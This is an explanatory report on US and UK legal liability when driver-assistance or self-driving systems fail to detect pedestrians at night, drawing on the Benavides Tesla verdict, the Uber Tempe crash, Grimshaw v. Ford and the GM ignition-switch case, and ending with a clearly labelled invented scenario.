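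Tesla could use this record to present the driver as a reckless man whom no design would have restrained. The claimants could reply that Tesla had recorded the misuse and let it continue. Their expert, Alan Moore, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts.

Causation was the weakest part of the claimants' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that they knew of no study showing that Autopilot users reach for their phones more often. McGee testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, but he had a reason to share the blame. NHTSA's finding that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive was better evidence, because it drew on many crashes. Bloom ruled that an injury can have several legal causes and left causation to the jury.

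She also let the claim about warnings go ahead. McGee had not read the manual, which would normally defeat such a claim. But the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and the claimants' other expert, Mary Cummings, testified that the warnings were hard to find there. Tesla could still be responsible if its choice of format was why he had not read them.

Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury in Benavides returned a $243 million verdict on 1 August 2025. It put two thirds of the fault on McGee, who had settled with the claimants separately. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School notes that Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. This probably helped the claimants, since jurors could not blame the victims for trusting Autopilot.

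Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Since Tesla was 33% responsible, the full compensation was about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

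Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or reduce the damages, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla (2025) argues that only its own share of the compensation should count, which would set the cap at about $128 million. If the full $129 million counts, the cap is $387 million, well above the punitive award.

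| Possible result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share, its constitutional argument | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | none | $43 million |

Tesla could also win outright or get a new trial. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want one of those results or, failing that, a cap on punitive damages of three times compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled as of early December 2026.

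The Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that companies will respond by offering fewer. It also warns that cars designed to brake for hazards outside their lane would brake for ones that don't exist. This is a fair objection to that design, but not to restricting where Autopilot works or monitoring the driver with a camera, the other two features the claimants said were missing.

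Another case, over a pedestrian's 2023 death in Arizona, came closer to the question of what a car must do when it cannot see. Tesla settled the lawsuit in June 2026, according to *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026). The crash had led to NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's degradation detection, according to *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026). Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether the car should have warned its driver earlier.

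### The Tempe crash

The NTSB found that Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her in 2018, which does not support the frequent description of her death as a failure of sensors in the dark. The car was then roughly 100 m away, and at about 70 km/h it needed 20 m of hard braking to stop.

Uber's software switched between labelling the pedestrian a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then did not brake for another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms.

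The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her conviction shows that a human supervisor can bear the criminal blame for a crash that better software would have prevented. It does not show that she was more to blame than Uber,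 because it is much easier to prove a crime by a person watching a phone than by a company whose faults are spread over many decisions.

### When no human is driving

In *Benavides*, the jury could assign 67% of the fault to McGee. If a driverless taxi ran the same stop sign, that share would fall on the companies that built and operated it, unless the victims or another driver were also at fault. The companies could still dispute how to divide the fault between them, for example if the operator had sent the taxi onto roads that the developer had excluded.

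The law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman have proposed holding a computer driver to the same standard of care as a human one, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. This would make the family's case much simpler, because they would only have to show that a careful person would have driven more slowly on an unlit road. They would not have to show what was wrong with the detector or propose a better one.

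Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach in criminal law. Once the relevant parts are in force, a person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. If the car signals that person to take over, the immunity lasts until a set transition period ends. A system that worked only in daylight would therefore have to give that signal well before dark.

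### Carmakers and their suppliers

Many carmakers buy the camera and its detector from a supplier such as Mobileye, but they choose the headlamps and decide where their cars may use the system. Either the supplier or the carmaker can therefore cause a night-time failure.

Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective, or if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the car and this made the car defective. The injured person can usually sue the carmaker over a defect in any part of the car, and leave the carmaker and supplier to divide the cost under their contract.

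Suppose the supplier promised that its detector would find 95% of pedestrians at 1 lux or more, and the carmaker sold the system for unlit roads at 0.2 lux. The detector met its specification, so most of the blame would fall on the carmaker. If the supplier had promised 95% at 0.2 lux and the detector found only 60%, the carmaker could try to recover its losses from the supplier. The contract would also help a victim's family, because it would show what both companies knew about how well the detector worked in the dark.

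In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Mobileye, which supplied the car's camera technology, made a similar argument, saying that the technology was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and could not yet handle vehicles crossing the road.

A carmaker has a similar defence if a customer modifies the car. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber had disabled whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 km/h before hitting her in the other three.

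## What changes if the manufacturer knew?

In US law, a manufacturer's knowledge of a defect has little effect on whether it must compensate someone hurt by the car, but a large effect on whether a jury may also award punitive damages. Criminal charges are rare, and in the General Motors ignition-switch case they were for hiding the defect rather than for selling cars that had it.

### Four degrees of knowledge

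The table shows roughly how US law treats a carmaker whose system misses pedestrians at night, depending on what the carmaker knew. Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness.

| The manufacturer's knowledge | Strict liability | Negligence | Punitive damages | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not have known | Unlikely in most states | No | No | No |
| Should have tested | Yes, if the design is defective | Yes | Rare, unless it avoided testing on purpose | Very unlikely |
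| Measured the weakness and is working on it | Yes, if the design is defective | Depends on its response | Unlikely | Unlikely if it reports what it must |
| Measured it and chose not to act | Yes, if the design is defective | Yes, if a reasonable fix existed | Possible | Mainly if it misleads a regulator |

In the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a jury applied three of these standards to the same facts. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years and died of the diseases it causes. The jury found six manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn him. It found only four of them negligent and none grossly negligent, the level of fault that could have led to punitive damages.

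Knowledge still matters a little in strict liability. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a company is strictly liable for a missing warning only if the risk was known or knowable at the time. The EU's defence similarly depends on what anyone could have discovered.

A company that measures a weakness and leaves it in place has not necessarily done wrong. If it honestly estimated that the extra sensor in the earlier example would cost more than its benefits were worth, leaving the sensor out was defensible. Refusing to retrain the detector would be much harder to defend if retraining cost $5 per car.

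### What an expert would know

The court in *Borel* held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They must keep up with research and test their own products rather than wait for others to report a danger. Doctors had been publishing cases of asbestosis since the 1920s, but none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

Given the night-time track tests and crash studies described earlier, carmakers can hardly claim not to know that vision systems can perform poorly in the dark. This general research shows that a carmaker should have tested its own system. It is weak evidence that anyone at the company consciously disregarded a danger, because it does not show how badly that company's system performs. A poor result for the company's own car, such as the Malibu's in IIHS's 2022 ratings, is much better evidence.

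### Evidence of knowledge in a trained model

The most direct evidence that the manufacturer knew is a test score for night images alone. If the test images are labelled by time of day, as BDD100K's are, calculating that score takes minutes. The hypothetical detector described earlier found 96.6% of pedestrians overall and 70% at night. A company that reported only the first figure would still have the data for the second, and an expert for the victim's family could calculate it years later. Claiming that nobody had checked would amount to admitting that the company should have.

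Counts of day and night images are weaker evidence. They show that the company knew of a likely cause, but not that it knew how many people the detector missed.

Hazard analyses can be the most damaging documents for a manufacturer, and also the most helpful. An analysis done under ISO 21448 may show that a named manager accepted the remaining risk of night-time failure, and why. If the reasons are good, the analysis is the manufacturer's best defence.

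Issue trackers, the databases in which engineers record faults, are harder to interpret. A ticket headed "misses pedestrians beyond headlights" and closed as "won't fix" would be very damaging in court. But a large software project has thousands of tickets, and the engineer who closed this one may have had no authority to spend $5 million on a fix. This matters because in California, a company generally pays punitive damages only if someone with real authority over its policy took part in the decision or approved it.

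Information can also stay within one department. *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, concerned a man who was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car in 2006. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its golf cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter to anyone else in the company.

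Companies often resist handing over such records. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses Tesla of trying to hide crash data from the court in the Benavides case. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in another Florida case asked the judge to rule in their favour as a sanction, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

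### Earlier crashes

Courts usually admit evidence of other crashes only if those crashes were substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit. They tend to apply this requirement less strictly when the plaintiff offers the evidence to show that the company had notice of a danger rather than to prove the defect.

Two crashes are easier to show to be similar if both cars used the same detector. If they ran the same version, engineers can replay the images from both crashes and check whether the detector failed in the same way. A crash in low sun, or one involving a version released before a major retraining, would be much less relevant to a pedestrian's death on an unlit road.

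A jury may never hear about other crashes, even relevant ones. *Jenks* describes a New Hampshire case about a snowplough mount in which the injured people wanted to use 14 other lawsuits as evidence. The state's supreme court agreed that the lawsuits were relevant to what the manufacturer knew. It still upheld their exclusion, because the manufacturer had already admitted knowing of the danger, and arguing over each lawsuit would probably have confused the jury with "a trial within a trial".

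### Later fixes and software updates

If a company improves its detector after a crash, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the victim's lawyers from using the improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists because companies might otherwise put off repairs until their lawsuits were over. A court may admit the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company disputes that, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. A carmaker that wants to exclude its update therefore cannot argue that no better detector was possible.

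The rule covers only measures taken after the injury that led to the lawsuit. According to the drafting committee's 1997 note, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the rule does not exclude a measure taken before that injury, even if the company took it after making the product.

This matters for over-the-air updates, which carmakers send to cars already on the road. If a company releases a better night detector in March, the rule excludes the update as proof of a defect in a lawsuit about a February crash, but not in one about an April crash in a car that had not yet received it. With a million cars on the road, crashes will probably happen both before and after any release date, so the rule protects a company that updates often in some lawsuits but not in others. The company still has good reason to release the update quickly, because every car that receives it is less likely to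 be in a later lawsuit.

State courts have their own rules. California's rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so a jury there could hear about the March update in the February case. Under the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer of a product defect can be used to prove the defect. Courts also disagree about what counts as a remedial measure. Many would admit an engineer's analysis of why the detector missed someone, even one written after the crash, because the analysis does not itself make any car safer.

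### The duty to warn after a sale

Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. This depends on four conditions, which are easier to meet for a connected car than for most products:

- **The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.** Crash uploads and internal tests can reveal one.
- **It can identify the people to warn, and can assume they are unaware of the risk.** It knows which cars run the detector. Whether their drivers are already aware is more debatable, because the manual mentions darkness.
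- **It can reach them effectively.** A message can appear on the car's screen.
- **The risk is great enough to justify the effort.** Sending the message costs very little.

In *Jenks*, Judge Joseph DiClerico predicted that New Hampshire would adopt section 10, and cited rulings from more than a dozen other jurisdictions that recognise a duty of this kind. In New Jersey, the duty can arise from what a company discovered, or should have discovered, after the sale, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*.

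Section 10 requires a company to warn customers but not to repair the product. Under section 11, a company is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall or the company began one and handled it carelessly. Sellers also don't usually have to tell past customers about every later improvement. Courts developed these limits when finding and repairing old products was expensive. That reasoning is weaker when a company can replace a detector overnight, but few courts have considered whether it must do so.

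Delaying an update can also cause deaths. If a retrained detector would prevent six deaths a year across a company's cars, each month of delay leads to half a death on average, a loss of $7.1 million at the US government's figure for the value of a life. The update still needs testing, because a bad one could make a million cars brake for shadows at once. It would be reasonable to spend several weeks on night runs and then release the update gradually, but not to hold back a finished update to make next year's model more attractive.

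### The federal duty to recall

Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker must notify NHTSA and owners once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. It has five working days to notify NHTSA. Section 30120 then requires the carmaker to repair the car, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation, at no charge to the owner.

In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) counted the five days from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. Under that interpretation, a company could not postpone a recall by never deciding whether a fault affects safety, as a literal reading of the rule would allow.

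That letter concerned an update meant to help Tesla's cars detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in low light. NHTSA was already investigating a dozen crashes that had injured 17 people and killed one, according to MBTmag's *U.S. Regulators Seek Answers from Tesla over Lack of Recall*. The agency asked Tesla which events had prompted the update and told it that an update which mitigates an unreasonable safety risk requires a recall notice (Morris, 2021). The investigation ended in December 2023 with a recall of about two million cars, but that recall concerned drivers' attention, so it did not settle whether poor detection in low light was itself a defect.

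It is also uncertain whether a weak night detector in pedestrian AEB counts as a safety defect, since no federal standard yet requires the system to work in the dark. A company could describe the weakness as a performance limit. That will be much harder once Standard 127 applies, because a car that fails a safety standard must be recalled even if the manufacturer thinks the failure is trivial, unless NHTSA grants an exemption. Tesla applied for an exemption in April 2024 over a lighting fault in Model 3 and Model Y cars, and NHTSA refused (Federal Register, 2026).

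### Grimshaw v. Ford

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) is the classic case of a carmaker that knew of a defect. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph (45 to 60 km/h). The fuel tank burst and the Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning Richard Grimshaw, who was 13.

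Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank could leak at 21 mph. Individual fixes cost between $1.80 and $9.95 per car, and a $15.30 package would have protected the tank at up to 34 to 38 mph. The results had gone up the chain of command. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that senior managers had gone ahead to save money, and an internal report on the savings from delaying fixes supported his testimony.

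The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, or 1.4 times his compensation, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. It ruled that conscious disregard of probable injury was enough for punitive damages, even if Ford had not intended to hurt anyone.

Ford had objected that a safer design is almost always possible, so a jury could find conscious disregard behind nearly any design decision. The court agreed that the injury must be probable, not just possible. This requirement excludes fewer cases than it seems to when a product sells by the million, because a fault that kills one user in a million each year is likely to kill someone every year. The cost of the fix and the number of people it would save probably matter more to a jury.

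Under *Grimshaw*, weighing safety against cost is not malicious in itself. The jury was told that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car, and the risk-utility test requires comparing costs and benefits. The damaging evidence against Ford was that it had refused a cheap fix for a serious danger. The appeal court did not rely on a more famous Ford document, which valued a life at about $200,000 and concerned fuel leaks in cars that roll over.

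The case is also an incomplete guide to punitive damages today. The court allowed the jury to find malice on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. California now requires clear and convincing evidence, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*. Gray's relatives could not seek punitive damages because California does not allow them in relatives' own wrongful death claims, though her estate could have sought them. The woman's family in the invented case could face the same obstacle.

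Indiana separately prosecuted Ford over three deaths in a Pinto. Epstein writes that the trial was moved about fifty miles to Winamac because of local feeling against the company. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. A company can therefore lose a civil case over a known danger and still be acquitted of a crime over the same design.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, sets out what GM knew:

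| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before production began in 2002 | A prototype fails GM's own specification, but the engineer in charge approves it |
| 2004–05 | Drivers report stalling; GM rejects a change to the key that costs less than a dollar per car |
| June 2005 | GM states publicly that the switch is not a safety concern |
| Spring 2012 | GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, know that the switch can disable airbags |
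| February 2014 | GM tells NHTSA, about 20 months later, and starts a recall |

In 2005, GM's engineers had measured the weakness in the ignition switch, but they treated the stalling it caused as an inconvenience rather than a safety hazard. A team that records missed pedestrians at night as a "performance limit" could make the same mistake.

In 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM admitted the facts, paid $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if it complied. Bloomberg (2015) reports that 2.59 million cars were recalled, so GM paid about $350 per car, compared with less than a dollar for the key. GM also set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits, according to the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*.

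The charges covered what GM hid from 2012 onwards, not its decision to approve the switch. Prosecutors charged no individual employees that day. When asked about the deal, chief prosecutor Preet Bharara said, "We apply the laws as we find them", according to Courthouse News. Because the case ended in an agreement, no court ruled on whether selling a car with a known defect is a federal crime.

The number of deaths linked to GM's ignition switch is disputed. GM had acknowledged 15 by then, while Bloomberg reported at least 124 and the Juneau Empire at least 169.

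### Limits on punitive damages

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and the official penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and that when the compensation is already large, punitive damages may have to be no larger than the compensation. A jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, but it may treat their injuries as evidence of how bad the conduct was.

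These limits can greatly reduce an award. In a case the California Supreme Court reviewed in 2005, Ford had concealed a used car's history of transmission repairs from its buyers. The jury awarded them $17,811.60 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 561 to one. The courts eventually reduced the punitive damages to $175,000.

If the invented family received $10 million in compensation, punitive damages could reach about $90 million under the looser limit and $10 million under the stricter one. A carmaker can pay either amount. But each new victim can bring another claim, so a known defect in a million cars could cost far more in total.

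### Does liability punish companies that test?

One objection to making punitive damages depend on knowledge is that it rewards ignorance, because a company that never measures how its system performs at night has no damaging test result for a jury to see. Experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi offer some support for this. Mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if the companies had carried out a cost-benefit analysis before leaving a risk in place.

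The main reply is that ignorance does not protect a company from paying compensation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a night-time weakness will kill 20 people and that each family that sues successfully receives $10 million. Testing costs $1 million. Retraining costs $5 million and prevents half the deaths.

| Share of families that win | Cost without testing | Cost with testing and retraining |
|---|---|---|
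| 100% | $200 million | $106 million |
| 6% | $12 million | $12 million |
| 2% | $4 million | $8 million |

Testing saves the manufacturer money if more than 6% of families win. Below that, not testing is cheaper, so the objection is strongest where victims rarely sue or cannot prove their case. Courts can reduce the advantage of not testing by treating a deliberate refusal to test as conscious disregard. Disclosure rules like those in the new EU directive would also reduce it by making it easier for victims to win.

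A company that tests its system and acts on the result is fairly safe from punitive damages. California's test, quoted in *Woolstrum v. Mailloux*, a case about escaped cattle, requires that the defendant knew of the probable harm and "deliberately failed to avoid" it. Records showing that the company started retraining, warned drivers and set a release date for the update are good evidence against deliberate failure, even if the update came too late for one victim.

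A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March 2026 but could return, according to 凤凰网. Protecting every company, whether or not it tests its systems, would do little to encourage testing.

A better model is the rule in New Jersey and a few other states that generally bars punitive damages over federally approved drugs unless the company withheld or misrepresented information. A similar safe harbour could protect a carmaker that measured its system's detection rate in the dark, gave NHTSA the result and fixed the weakness by an agreed date. Victims should still receive compensation, because the company's good conduct does not reduce their injuries.

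### From a night test to a crash

Suppose a carmaker has 400,000 cars on the road with the same detector. All the events and figures below are invented.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers split their test results by light for the first time. The detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 62% on unlit roads. |
| 1 | An engineer estimates that retraining would cost $5 million, take eight months and save about one life a year. |
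| 3 | A committee chaired by a vice-president defers the work to the next model, noting that the manual already mentions darkness. |
| 6 | The company sells the car that will be in the fatal crash. |
| 8 and 14 | Two of its cars hit pedestrians on unlit roads without braking. |
| 15 | NHTSA asks about night performance. The company gives only its overall score, 93%. |
| 16 | The new model goes on sale with a retrained detector that would also run on the older cars. |
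| 24 | The car sold in month 6 kills a woman on an unlit road. |
| 25 | The company sends the retrained detector to all its older cars. |

The family's strict liability claim for compensation would be much the same if the company had never run the test. They would still have to prove that a better detector was feasible by month 6 and would have saved her. The company could reply that even if it had started in month 1, retraining would have taken until month 9. The family would answer that nothing had prevented the company from collecting night images years earlier. The test makes negligence easier to prove, because from month 1 the company knew of the weakness and an affordable fix.

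**Punitive damages.** The decision in month 3 is the family's best evidence. A senior manager turned down a $5 million fix that the company's own engineer expected to save one life a year. The US government would value that life at $14.2 million. The company can argue that the estimate was rough and that the committee believed the manual was enough. That argument is weaker after the crashes in months 8 and 14, and weaker still after month 16, when the company had a finished fix and did not release it.

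**Evidence.** The judge would probably admit the two earlier crashes to show notice if the detector failed in the same way in those crashes. Rule 407 does not exclude the new model's detector, because it went on sale before the woman died. The rule excludes the update in month 25 as proof of a defect, but not to prove the update was feasible if the company disputes it.

**Duties after the sale.** By month 8 at the latest, the company had good reason to put a warning on the cars' screens. The family would have to show that such a warning would have made the driver slow down. NHTSA could argue that the company should have recognised a safety defect by month 14 and started a recall within five working days. If the weakness was a safety defect, the update in month 25 also needed a recall notice.

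**Criminal charges.** The company's answer to NHTSA in month 15 creates the greatest risk of criminal charges. The 93% it reported was accurate, but NHTSA had asked about night performance, for which the company had a figure of 62%. GM admitted giving NHTSA presentations that were misleading because they were incomplete. Prosecutors would have to show that someone meant to mislead the agency, and emails about which figure to send could settle that.

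If the committee had instead approved the retraining in month 3, warned drivers in month 4, given NHTSA both scores and sent out the update in month 12, the new detector might still have missed the woman in month 24. Her family could still have claimed compensation if a reasonable design would have saved her, but they would have had very little basis for seeking punitive damages.
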